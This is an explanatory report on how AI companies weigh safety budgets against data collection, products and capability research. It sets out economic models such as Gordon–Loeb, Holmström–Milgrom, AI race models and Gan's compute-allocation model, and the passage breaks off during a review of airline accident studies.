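# How large companies weigh AI safety budgets against data collection and products

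## How a large company divides money, staff and computing power

A company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) divides its budget between safety work, which is meant to stop its systems from causing harm, and building, improving and selling those systems. Safety work covers alignment research (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests. It also covers AI security, the protection of AI systems, their data and the systems they can reach against theft, misuse and unauthorised access. Safety work is done both by large technology groups that add AI to existing products and by frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general AI models. In both kinds of company, safety teams compete with other teams for the same staff and computing power, and the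 company must decide how to divide them.

Safety work needs money, staff, compute and calendar time. Staff are listed separately from money because a company can approve a budget and still refuse to move the few engineers who know a system well. Compute is the processing capacity of a company's chips, which training, research and customers all share. Calendar time appears in no budget, but a company must leave six weeks before release to run a six-week test on a finished model.

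Even the chipmaker Nvidia is short of compute for its own researchers. *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026) reports, from an interview with Nvidia research head Bryan Catanzaro, that the chief executive turns down his requests for chips because customers have already bought them, at more than $30,000 each. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, split its compute roughly equally between research and development (R&D) and serving customers in 2025. In 2024 R&D took more, about $5 billion against $1.8 billion, though Epoch AI warns that these figures rely on investor documents that still projected the last quarter. Final training runs take only a small share of R&D compute at the three companies Epoch AI compared. Experiments take much of the rest, and safety experiments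 have to share that compute with other experiments. According to one reader's comment on the newsletter ChinaTalk, which is thin evidence, research teams receive their compute budgets in advance and do not bargain with the customer side from day to day. If so, a safety team that misses the budget date has to wait for the next one.

Safety work competes for money, staff and computing power mainly with data collection, products and capability research. Data collection supplies the text, recordings and user behaviour that models learn from. Every later model can use this data, and competitors may be unable to buy it. Products bring in revenue and users by a date a manager can name in advance. Capability research, which aims to make models more able rather than less likely to cause harm, produces a better model and better scores on public tests. Successful safety work prevents a leak or an accident,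 and economists have models of why firms undervalue such avoided losses. The same manager often oversees both safety and the work competing with it, and can therefore face production pressure, the pull of deadlines, costs and output targets on people who are also responsible for safety.

### The budget cycle

Once a company has a few hundred employees, it usually plans on two schedules. Top executives agree on a yearly financial plan, which sets how many people the company may hire, and teams decide every quarter or half-year what those people will do. Rachitsky and Gilbreth's *The Secret to a Great Planning Process* describes a four-step version from their time at Airbnb and Eventbrite, in which leaders explain the company's aims, teams respond with plans, leaders merge the plans into one, and teams commit to the result. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Preparing For the Annual or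 Biannual Planning*, most companies end up with a similar mix of orders from above and proposals from below.

*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2022) reports a survey of finance chiefs on how their companies choose what to fund. In the traditional pattern, lower managers propose projects and headquarters selects among them. The survey found layers of approval and separate divisional budgets, and substantial parts of the capital budget never reach top management. Firms also tend to give divisions fairly even shares, which protects a division in a poor year but does little for a safety team that sits inside a division and has to bargain with its product managers.

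The criteria for dividing funds matter as much as the layers of decision-making. Graham, Harvey and Puri (2015), in *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms*, surveyed more than 1,000 chief executives and finance chiefs. They found that most companies divide funds among divisions by net present value, the divisional manager's reputation, the timing of a project's cash flows and senior managers' "gut feel". Net present value is the sum of a project's yearly receipts minus costs, with later years scaled down because money next year is worth less than money now. A net amount C_t in year *t* counts as C_t / (1 + r)^t, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. Net present value and timing both count against a request whose benefit is avoiding a loss at some unknown date. Reputation and gut feel can help or hurt such a request, since a trusted security chief or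 a recent break-in at a competitor may persuade managers to approve one that net present value would rule out. Both surveys cover companies in general and rely on what executives report about themselves, so they describe only ordinary budgeting.

### One request, from proposal to launch

Suppose a company is building a system to store recordings of customers' conversations, which it will use to train its next voice assistant. The security team asks for twenty engineers for a year to encrypt the recordings, cut the number of employees who can open them, and log every access.

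The request starts as an entry in a risk register, a table of known dangers. Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) write in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that an entry should include a scenario, its likelihood and impact, a priority, a response with its cost, and an owner who answers for the risk. The request can fail at this stage if the risk has no owner. One team adds recordings to the store, another runs the servers and a third trains models on the recordings, so each can reasonably regard a theft as another team's problem. The entry then stays in the register, even though nobody has refused the request.

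Next, somebody estimates the cost of the request. At an assumed $400,000 per engineer, twenty engineers cost $8 million. To estimate the benefit, Quinn and colleagues multiply the loss from an event by its probability and call the result exposure. If a theft would cost the company $100 million and the engineers would cut the chance of one in the coming year from 5 percent to 1 percent, they would reduce exposure by $4 million, and the request looks like a waste. If the chance started at 11 percent instead, the reduction would be $10 million and the request would pay for itself.

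The company has never lost such a store, so nobody there can tell 5 percent from 11. A request can fail because nobody can measure this benefit, even when there is no ill will. Quinn and colleagues say that companies often put security risks into dollars ad hoc, sometimes with less rigour than they apply to other risks. The $100 million also leaves out external harm, the harm from a failure that falls on people outside the company and so does not enter its accounts. Here those people are the customers whose conversations a thief could publish. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) reports similar problems from its interviews. Practitioners said that ill-informed trade-offs against performance dominated their organisations' discussions, and that they still only hoped for measures of success that included effects on society.

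The planners then rank the request. A product team wants fifteen of the same engineers for a feature with a sales forecast. The request's chances look poor, judging by *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of "responsible AI", the industry's broad name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. It reports that even leaders with responsible-AI duties often steer hiring towards products and models. Practitioners in those studies tried to win support by pointing to legal duties, customers' demands and the company's long-term reputation. Catanzaro told Goldman that his team's work at Nvidia gained resources as colleagues came to see its importance to the company, and he presents it as a matter of Nvidia's future. A security team can try the same argument, though security is harder to present that way.

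The company grants the security team eight engineers, defers six to the next half-year and refuses six. The team uses the eight to encrypt the recordings and leaves the access lists and logs for later. Deferred work needs a written plan to avoid being dropped. US federal agencies must keep such a plan for each system, with tasks, resources and completion dates, but a private company may have no such duty. In the autumn, the request for the six deferred engineers will have to compete again, this time with new requests.

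Someone has to sign for the risk that remains. Quinn and colleagues give four responses to a risk: accept it, transfer part of it (by insurance, for instance), mitigate it, or avoid it by ensuring the event cannot happen. They reserve acceptance for risks within the limits that senior leaders have set. In a wider sense, risk acceptance means a manager's recorded decision to leave a known weakness unrepaired, temporarily or permanently, even if the risk exceeds those limits. At the imagined company, the head of the voice assistant signs. That manager will miss a sales target if the store closes and may well have changed jobs before any theft is discovered.

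Eleven months later the assistant reaches launch review, the check a product must pass before release. In some companies safety staff can block a product at this review, and in others they can only advise. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which leading firms set risk thresholds that AI tools must meet before deployment, and boards drawn from several departments oversee the work. The reviewer finds that four hundred employees can still open the recordings and that no log shows who has. Repairs would take two months, but the launch is nine days away, on a date the executives set before the security team filed its request. The reviewer records the weakness, the head of the assistant signs a second acceptance, and the product ships, although none of the people involved would say they had decided against safety.

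### Underfunding, overruling and late involvement

Safety work can lose out in three ways that are easy to confuse. Underfunding means the work lacks the money, staff or compute it needs. Overruling means safety staff do the work and object, but someone with more authority goes ahead anyway. Late involvement means safety staff join after others have set the design or launch date. The voice assistant suffered from underfunding, with eight engineers instead of twenty, and from late involvement. It would also have been a case of overruling if a reviewer had objected and a vice-president had launched it anyway.

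A safety team may be underfunded, overruled or involved too late, and these problems have different remedies. A company's safety share is the part of its money, staff or compute that goes to safety work. A reserved share is a minimum fixed in advance, which other projects cannot draw on. Reserving a share helps an underfunded team, but not one that finishes its tests and is then overruled, which needs the power to block a launch. It also doesn't help a team that first hears of a product a week before release. Investigators can find underfunding in budgets and unfilled posts. Overruling may leave a written objection followed by a contrary decision, though it may leave no record. To identify late involvement, investigators need to know when the team learned of the product and when it was released.

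Deng and colleagues find signs of all three. More than 120 of the 161 studies they reviewed mention that companies often rank responsible-AI work below other AI development. Practitioners describe severely understaffed teams, pushback from leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch, and timelines set by product teams that leave room only for surface-level evaluation. The pushback most resembles overruling, but it can also come before any work has begun, in which case it is closer to underfunding. In *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 people in 10 organisations who had to ship AI products while upholding responsible-AI norms, and found that both top-down and bottom-up structures put burdens on them that kept them from doing so. Much of this literature concerns fairness and explainability, so applying it to AI security requires inference. Five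 of the nine researchers behind the review work at Microsoft Research, which is part of one of the companies whose budgets are in question.

### What counts as safety spending

Calculating the share of spending that goes to safety requires identifying which spending counts as safety, and much of it has two purposes. The clearest example is training a model to follow instructions. A company pays people to write and rank answers, then trains the model on their preferences. This makes the model more likely to refuse a request for help with a weapon. It also makes the model more likely to answer ordinary questions the way customers want, which is something they pay for. The company can't divide its payroll between the two effects.

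Measuring results instead of spending does not solve the problem. *Safetywashing* (2024), named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains, found that many safety properties are closely tied to general capability. A developer can therefore score better on a "safety" test just by training a larger model, and advertise the result as progress. The paper recommends reporting how closely each safety test tracks capability, and treating as safety research only goals that can be measurably separated from capability. That rule is clear for research, but applied to budgets it might exclude instruction training, which does prevent some harm. A rule that counted everything with some safety effect would include most of the company's work.

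Ordinary IT security is also hard to classify, because the staff who manage passwords and patch servers protect both the payroll system and the files that contain a trained model. A developer with 1,000 employees might have 20 doing alignment research, 60 training models to follow instructions and 120 working in IT security. Its safety share of staff would be 2 percent counting only the first group, 8 percent counting the first two, or 20 percent counting all three, and each figure would be accurate under its own definition. Its safety share of compute could be different again, since IT security uses few AI chips. The few safety shares that developers publish therefore mean little without their definitions. Published accounts of spending seldom help. Epoch AI, working from press reports, divides Anthropic's 2025 expenses of about $9.7 billion into $4.1 billion for R&D compute, $2.7 billion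 for the compute that serves customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else, with no separate line for safety.

### The kinds of evidence

Understanding how companies make these choices requires combining several kinds of evidence. Economic models show what a profit-seeking firm would do under stated assumptions, which real managers may not share. Statistical studies of older industries can compare many firms over many years, but those firms do not build AI. Company disclosures contain figures that the company itself selected and defined. Surveys and interviews cover the people who file the requests, or at least those willing to talk. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two ran controlled experiments, so this research is much better at describing obstacles than at showing how often they decide the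 outcome. Documented cases include names, dates and sometimes the written objection itself, but they usually come to light because something went wrong, and requests granted in full do not prompt inquiries.

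## Economic models of safety spending

The security team that wanted twenty engineers for the voice assistant had to show that the engineers would prevent a loss larger than their cost. Economists have turned that comparison into a formula for how much a firm should spend. They have also identified several reasons why a firm might spend less than is good for its customers, or even for itself. Every model below assumes a decision-maker who consistently pursues a stated goal, so the models are better at showing what a goal implies than at describing any particular company.

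### The Gordon–Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out the standard model of security spending. A firm holds some information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan, and must decide how much extra to spend on protecting it. The vulnerability *v* is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds. The potential loss *L* is the money the firm would lose in a breach, multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one. Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attempt fixed, because a firm can usually do more about its defences than about who attacks it. If the firm spends nothing extra, its expected loss is *vL*.

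The firm then spends *z* dollars, and the function *S(z, v)* gives the probability that an attack still succeeds. With no spending, *S* equals *v*. Each further dollar lowers *S*, but by less than the dollar before it, and no finite sum brings *S* all the way to zero. The net benefit of the spending is

[*v* − *S(z, v)*]*L* − *z*

The term in brackets is the reduction in the probability of a breach. Multiplying it by *L* gives the loss the firm can expect to avoid, and subtracting the cost, *z*, gives the expected net benefit. The firm does best by spending until the last dollar reduces expected loss by one dollar.

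The benefit can never exceed the expected loss, *vL*, so the best level of spending, *z*, is always below *vL*. The gap depends on the shape of *S*, and Gordon and Loeb analyzed two classes of curve. The first is *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys and β is at least 1. The second is *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), under which highly vulnerable information becomes extremely expensive to protect. They proved that for both classes the best spending never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37 percent. When β equals 1, the limit is 25 percent. These are shares of expected loss, not of a company's budget, so they are not evidence for or against proposals to reserve a third of AI research budgets for safety.

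If breach risk follows the curve *v*^(α*z* + 1), the team in charge of a company's most exposed system can be denied funding because the system is so exposed. With α at 0.00001 and *L* at $400,000, the firm should spend nothing when *v* is below roughly 0.1, because the information is already safe, or above roughly 0.7, because a dollar then hardly lowers the risk. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a plan to sell a business unit, which so many employees and outside contacts may leak that even mild secrecy costs too much.

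### A worked example

Suppose a company's store of recordings has a vulnerability of 0.6, a breach would cost $10 million and, for simplicity, an attack is certain. Then *L* is $10 million and the expected loss is $6 million. Let *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1) with α = 0.00001 per dollar.

The first $100,000 halves the probability of a breach, from 60 to 30 percent, and saves $3 million of expected loss. The next $100,000 brings it to 20 percent and saves $1 million. The seventh $100,000 still saves about $107,000, but the eighth saves only about $83,000, which is less than it costs. The exact stopping point for this curve is

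*z* = (√(*v*α*L*) − 1)/α = (√60 − 1)/0.00001 ≈ $675,000

At that point, the company has spent about 11 percent of its original expected loss, well under the ceiling. The remaining risk of a breach is 7.7 percent, and the expected loss has fallen from $6 million to about $775,000. Judged by its own costs and losses, the company would be right to refuse the next security request.

The best amount to spend is very sensitive to α, which the company cannot observe. If a dollar bought a fifth as much protection, that amount would rise to about $1.23 million and a 17 percent risk would remain. If a dollar bought a hundredth as much, the company should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save only 60 cents. Doubt about how well security work performs can therefore be a reason to spend more or to spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to find the probabilities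 their model requires. The planners of the voice assistant likewise could not tell a 5 percent chance of theft from an 11 percent one.

### Where the 37 percent ceiling fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their ceiling holds for every curve that meets their conditions. Willemson's 2006 paper, *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. Willemson's curves take the form *S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*, where *b* is the price of complete protection. Under the original conditions *S* cannot reach zero, but Willemson showed that reshaping the far end of the curve can satisfy them without changing the best choice of *z*.

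As *k* falls towards 2, the best spending can approach 50 percent of expected loss. If complete protection for the same store of recordings costs $6 million, with *v* still at 0.6 and *L* at $10 million, the company should spend $3 million in the limiting case where *k* equals 2. This is more than four times the earlier answer for the same vulnerability and loss. If the second derivative of the curve may jump, *k* can fall towards 1 and the best spending can approach 100 percent. The curve is then almost a straight line, so each dollar buys about as much protection as the last until protection is complete, and complete protection is worth buying when it costs slightly less than the expected loss.

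According to Willemson, Hausken had already published counterexamples, but these departed further from the original model. They included logistic, or S-shaped, curves, in which early spending achieves little and later spending achieves much more. Willemson later argued in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that the original conditions also lack a restriction on how a system's remaining vulnerability depends on its initial vulnerability.

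The ceiling still holds for a large array of curves, an extension that *Investing in Cybersecurity* credits to the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov. According to that paper, the counterexamples occur where Lelarge's assumptions fail. *SECAdvisor* (2023) states that the ceiling holds when *S* is log-convex, meaning that each further dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

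Ordinary security work can violate that condition. If four hundred employees can open the recordings and the company removes access for three hundred, a thief still has a hundred accounts to try. Removing the last hundred may reduce the risk more than removing the first three hundred did. Work like this is worth starting only if the company will finish it. If the planning process grants eight of the twenty engineers needed, the company may pay for only the unproductive part.

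The 37 percent ceiling also assumes that the attacker does not react. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker with its own goals and resources. A defender who cares only about average outcomes may then do best by spending up to the whole potential loss. The best choice can jump from spending everything to spending nothing as the initial vulnerability changes. The paper finds that the Gordon–Loeb answer is too low over broad ranges of vulnerability. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) instead lets attacks arrive in clusters. A company that cites 37 percent as a limit on its security budget is therefore assuming a lot about its defences and its attackers.

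### The case for judging safety by expected loss

The rule about the last dollar still holds despite these objections, and it supports a strong argument for making safety compete for money like any other project. Suppose the company has three stores identical to the one above and $2.02 million for security. If it spends everything on one store, the risk there falls to 2.8 percent, but the other two stay at 60 percent and the total expected loss is about $12.3 million. If it spends a third on each, the risk at all three falls to 7.7 percent and the total expected loss is about $2.3 million. Safety gets the same share of the company's money in both cases, so the company has to compare expected losses to decide where to spend it.

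Such a comparison also shows the company when to stop spending on one danger, which frees money for another. It can help a security team win funding, because the first $100,000 spent on the store returns thirty times its cost, and few product proposals could match that. A reserved share, by contrast, stays the same when a new danger appears or an old one disappears.

The argument depends on accurate estimates of the loss and the probabilities. Gordon and Loeb assume that new security measures carry no fixed costs and that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. They consider risk neutrality unrealistic for catastrophic losses, which they exclude. A more cautious firm would spend more. Their method therefore suits the kinds of leaks and break-ins that companies have already suffered and whose losses they can estimate.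 It is much less suited to the rare, very large accidents that concern safety teams at frontier developers, because the probability of such an accident is a guess and the loss may have no upper limit.

### External harm in numbers

The worked example counts only the company's own loss. Suppose a breach would cost the company $10 million and do another $30 million of harm to the customers whose conversations a thief could publish. Setting *L* to the total of $40 million in the same formula gives the level of spending that would be best for the company and its customers combined.

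| Harm that enters the calculation | Best spending | Remaining risk of a breach | Expected total harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's $10 million | about $675,000 | 7.7% | $3.1 million |
| All $40 million | about $1.45 million | 3.9% | $1.5 million |

Spending the extra $775,000 on security would save customers about $1.16 million and the company about $387,000. The combined savings would be twice the cost, but the company would lose money, so a company that maximises profit would not spend it.

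With this curve, the company's choice makes a breach twice as likely as it would be at the social optimum if the company bears a quarter of the harm, and ten times as likely if it bears a hundredth. If the company's own loss from a breach were below about $167,000, it would spend nothing, however much the customers stood to lose.

Gordon and colleagues later extended the model to include external harm. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports their finding that counting this harm raises optimal spending by at most 37 percent of the expected external loss. In the example, that loss is $18 million, so the limit is about $6.6 million, far above the $775,000 required under this curve. Because the extension builds on the original model, its limit may also fail for curves like Willemson's.

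External harm is a reason to change the figure the company enters for *L*, but not the method itself. If a court or regulator made the company pay the other $30 million after a breach, the company would spend $1.45 million under the formula, even if its managers never considered the customers. But this incentive is limited by what the company can pay. A company worth $20 million cannot cover $40 million of harm, so part of the harm stays external whatever the law requires. In an accident on the scale that some AI researchers fear, almost all of the harm would stay external.

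### Rewards for measurable output

A company can also spend too little by its own standards. Gordon and Loeb treat the firm as one decision-maker and note that they did not model conflicts of interest between senior management and the security chief. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) provide a theory of such conflicts in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*.

In one economic model, an employer pays a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The employer cannot see the effort, only imperfect measures of what it produces, and pays a salary plus a bonus for measured output. Because the tasks compete for the worker's limited time and attention, a bonus for one task raises effort on it and reduces effort on the others. If the employer can measure product launches but has no usable measure of accidents prevented, a strong launch bonus draws effort away from safety work.

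The model also yields the bonus the employer should choose. In a simple version with two tasks, where the worker does not mind risk and only launch work has a measure, the best bonus per unit of launch work is

*B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

Here *B*₁ is the value to the company of another unit of launch work, *B*₂ is the value of another unit of safety work, and *d* is how much safety work each extra unit of launch work displaces. If launch work is worth $100 a unit, safety work is worth $150 and *d* is one half, the best bonus is $25. An employer who looked only at launches would offer $100. Holmström and Milgrom also found that the best bonus is zero when the measured task is worthless without the unmeasured one, both draw on the same pool of effort, and the worker will do a reasonable amount of work for a flat salary.

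Under this theory, even a careful manager of the voice assistant may spend less than $675,000 on safety if that sum is best for the company. The manager earns a bonus for shipping on the agreed date, and access logs take engineers away from that goal. No later report will credit anyone for preventing a theft. Making the company liable for customers' losses would not fully solve this, because the company would pay the damages while the manager still collected the launch bonus.

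One remedy is to tie pay to measured safety, but a bad measure creates a new distortion. *Safetywashing* found that many safety scores rise with general capability, so a bonus based on such a score would reward capability research. Another remedy, suggested by Holmström and Milgrom's work on job design, is to give hard-to-measure tasks to one set of people and easily measured tasks to another. This is an economic argument for a separate safety team on steady salaries. The team will still need engineers, compute and launch delays from managers whose pay depends on output, so departments will have to negotiate the tradeoff that each employee would otherwise face in dividing their own time.

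The theory alone cannot show how strong this effect is in a given company, because that depends on how the company pays its managers. Executives told Graham and colleagues that budgets depend partly on reputation and senior managers' judgement. Where promotion also depends on them, a manager has some reason to protect work that no measure captures.

### Rivalry between developers

Competition can lower safety spending even in a company that has solved its internal conflicts. Suppose each dollar spent on securing the stored recordings also cost the company 50 cents in sales lost to a faster competitor. Its optimal spending would fall from $675,000 to about $532,000, and the remaining risk would rise from 7.7 to 9.5 percent.

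*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its system causes no disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a competitor wins safely. The parameter *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing to another team.

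In the version where teams know each other's capabilities, suppose the leading team is ahead by a margin Δ and chooses a safety level *p*. To overtake it, the next team must cut its own safety to just under *p* − Δ. The next team can expect a payoff of about *p* − Δ if it wins that way and (1 − *e*)*p* if it lets the leader win, so it overtakes only if *p* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e*, with a maximum of 1, without giving the next team a reason to cut its safety and win.

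With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity reduces that to 60 percent. With enmity halved and a lead of 0.5, the leader could be perfectly safe. The race is dangerous even though no team in the model prefers a disaster to a competitor's safe success. The danger also increases as teams learn more about one another's capabilities and their own, which challenges the expectation that openness about progress would calm a race.

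Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model the race as something closer to a budget decision. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, explains that in their model each firm decides once, at the outset, how much to put into speed and how much into safety, or one planner decides for all of them. A sensible planner might also accept some risk to get the benefits earlier, so low safety spending alone does not prove that rivalry is to blame. Only the difference between the firms' choice and the planner's should be attributed to the firms' situation.

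Race models depend on the premise that safety work slows a developer down. This is plausible when a company tests an AI model for six weeks before release, or uses compute for safety work that would otherwise train a stronger model. The premise is weaker where safety work helps to sell the product. Customers may insist on good security, and training an AI model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. Competition could even increase this kind of spending. Race models also have a single winner, whereas companies selling AI services today share a market.

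### Gan's model of compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, moves the question from money to compute and studies a single frontier developer. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. During that time the developer divides its compute so that

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

where *x* is the share for capability research, *s* the share for safety research and *i* the share for serving customers. The reference split is 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. With that split the period lasts 18 months, while total compute doubles every six months.

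A regulator, not the company, then changes the shares to minimise the probability of catastrophe, which Gan defines as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator can reduce service to customers only by a limited amount, and it cannot delay any level of capability by more than 12 months, since a competitor might otherwise overtake the company.

Both kinds of research have diminishing returns. Halving the compute for capability research slows it to about 71 percent of its earlier pace and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. Safety research builds up knowledge that scales down all later danger, at a speed relative to the reference split of

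½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute because it comes from studying the models the developer has deployed. Tripling the safety share from 5 to 15 percent speeds up learning by only about 37 percent.

Gan divides the danger into a part that builds up with each month a model of a given capability is in use and a part that comes from each step to a stronger model. Gan multiplies both parts by *e* raised to minus the stock of safety knowledge, then sums the result over the period to get a cumulative hazard *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

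#### Who gives up the compute

The regulator can take extra compute for safety from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers does not delay any new capability, but customers have less service in the meantime. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days, which gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate before stronger models arrive but also prolongs exposure to the models already in use. On balance, a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard in the baseline than a unit taken from customers.

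Slower research also affects customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research no longer needs after the period ends. Gan therefore compares how much hazard each option removes per unit of customer service lost. Taking compute from customers removes 0.084. Taking it from capability research removes 0.062 if customers can use 95 percent of all compute after the period ends, because the delay then postpones a large expansion of service, and 0.111 if they can use only 45 percent.

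Customers and capability research are equally good sources of funding when customers can use 63.5 percent after the takeoff period, which Gan calls the funding threshold. Customers are the better source above this threshold, while capability research should also contribute below it. Because the threshold refers to what customers can use, it is neither a recommended safety share nor a limit on research.

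In the main scenario, the regulator may reduce customers' service over the period by 11.5 percent. If all the extra compute for safety comes from customers at a constant rate, their share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent and the safety share rises from 5 to about 14.8 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

Making the same sacrifice in the early months lowers it to 51 percent. In that plan, more than a third of compute goes to safety at the start, and the share returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Knowledge gained early protects everything that comes later, and customers lose less early on because models are weaker and chips scarcer. Letting the regulator also cut capability research improves the result by less than one percentage point.

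Gan also runs the scenario with a starting probability of 25 percent, which the same policy reduces to 14 percent. This run does not independently confirm the first, because Gan rescales the danger and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Converting the probabilities back to cumulative hazard shows that the policy removes about 49 percent of it in both runs.

#### Which assumptions carry the results

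These probabilities come from a scenario, and Gan says explicitly that they are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adapts another of the group's judgements to set the productivity of safety research, so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75 percent to 40 percent. Changing such inputs one at a time shows how much each affects the result. The last column below gives the result when customers supply all the extra safety compute on the best schedule Gan found.

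| Assumption | Funding threshold | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 63.5% | 51.0% |
| A 12-month pause would leave a 30% risk | 64.5% | 43.2% |
| A 12-month pause would leave a 50% risk | 62.0% | 58.1% |
| The takeoff period lasts 36 months | 60.9% | 25.4% |
| The starting risk is 25% | 63.5% | 13.8% |

The threshold hardly moves in these tests, while the probability of catastrophe ranges from 14 to 58 percent. The fall from 75 to 51 percent depends mostly on how well safety research works. In a harsher test, Gan keeps the underlying dangers fixed and cuts the productivity of safety research to a quarter. The starting risk is then 97.9 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent reduces it only to 96.8 percent. The main scenario also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. If the danger continues, starting at the full monthly rate reached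 at the end of that period, the same safety share leaves a risk above 99 percent.

The 63.5 percent threshold is sensitive to how quickly extra compute loses value to customers. Gan assumes that the value of service grows with the square root of its quantity. With a fourth root, the threshold rises to 240 percent, which no customer share can reach, so some compute should always come from capability research. With a power of three quarters, it falls to 43 percent, and compute should come from customers in both of the cases above. Gan notes that short-run price data suggest that value flattens quickly, which favours taking compute from capability research, although demand may respond more over longer periods.

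Which source of compute is cheaper also depends on the initial split between capability research and customers. If capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute, cutting it causes little delay, and it is the cheaper source however much compute customers can use. If it uses less than 42 percent, customers are the cheaper source even if they could use no extra compute later. Gan interprets one developer's 2026 accounts as showing a share above 64 percent.

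The model does not explain why a company would choose 5 percent. Its developer has no aims of its own, its regulator can see and enforce every division of compute, and competitors appear only as the 12-month limit. A real developer dividing its own compute would consider the revenue it gave up and only the harm it bore itself, and its managers would face the incentives that Holmström and Milgrom describe. If the scenario is roughly right, Gan's figures are relevant to what a regulator should ask for.

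Gan tested constant shares of compute reserved for safety against 13 versions of how safety research might work, with the regulator setting the share before knowing which version was true. In the ten versions where safety work did not also advance capability, setting the share in advance raised the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points over the best choice with full knowledge. Where safety work did advance capability, the increase reached 5.9 points in the main case. A larger share would have been better there, but the regulator could not have known this when setting it. Uncertainty about how productive safety research will be is thus a weaker objection to a fixed share of compute than the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research.

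## Studies of safety under financial pressure in other industries

The Gordon–Loeb formula for the best amount to spend on security does not include last year's profit or this year's earnings target. If firms have more accidents when their profits fall or when they are close to an earnings target, they must be setting their safety spending in some other way. Economists have looked for this pattern in airlines, factories, mines and hospitals.

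Researchers can rarely observe safety spending directly. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) reports that companies generally do not track what they spend on workplace safety. Researchers therefore infer how safety changed from counts of accidents, injuries or data breaches.

### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. The measure of financial health is the operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax. Rose related it to accidents as follows:

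expected accidents = *D* × exp(β₀ + β₁*m* + other factors)

Here *D* is the number of departures in thousands and *m* is the previous year's margin. An accident reduces profit in the year it happens, so using the same year's margin would have confused cause and effect. The other factors include average flight length, the airline's experience and the year.

Rose estimated β₁ at −0.97, so each extra percentage point of margin was associated with about 1 percent fewer accidents. An increase of one standard deviation, 7.6 points, was associated with a 7.4 percent drop in accidents, from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The standard error is 0.54, so this estimate alone just misses statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. The estimate became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, so it is unlikely that the result only reflects well-run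 airlines being both more profitable and safer.

The effect seemed strongest at small airlines. Rose found no clear effect at the six largest, which included American, Delta and United, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out the same effect at airlines of all sizes. If the difference is real, it may be because regulators watch the largest airlines more closely or because those airlines can raise money more easily. Either would be a reason for caution in applying the average result to large companies.

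Rose also examined incidents, which are hazardous events that cause no death, serious injury or substantial damage. Airlines had about 87 incidents per million departures, compared with 3 accidents. At 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986, a profit margin one percentage point higher was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small carriers, but more at large ones. However, incident figures depend on how fully airlines report. International flights appeared to have only 1 to 5 percent of the incidents expected on comparable domestic flights, and Rose suspected that airlines were failing to report many of them.

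### Cash shortages and workplace injuries

Workplace injuries are far more common than plane crashes. Cohn and Wardlaw combined a US government survey of injuries with company accounts for 2002 to 2009. Their sample has 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 firms. These workplaces had about four injuries per 100 employees each year.

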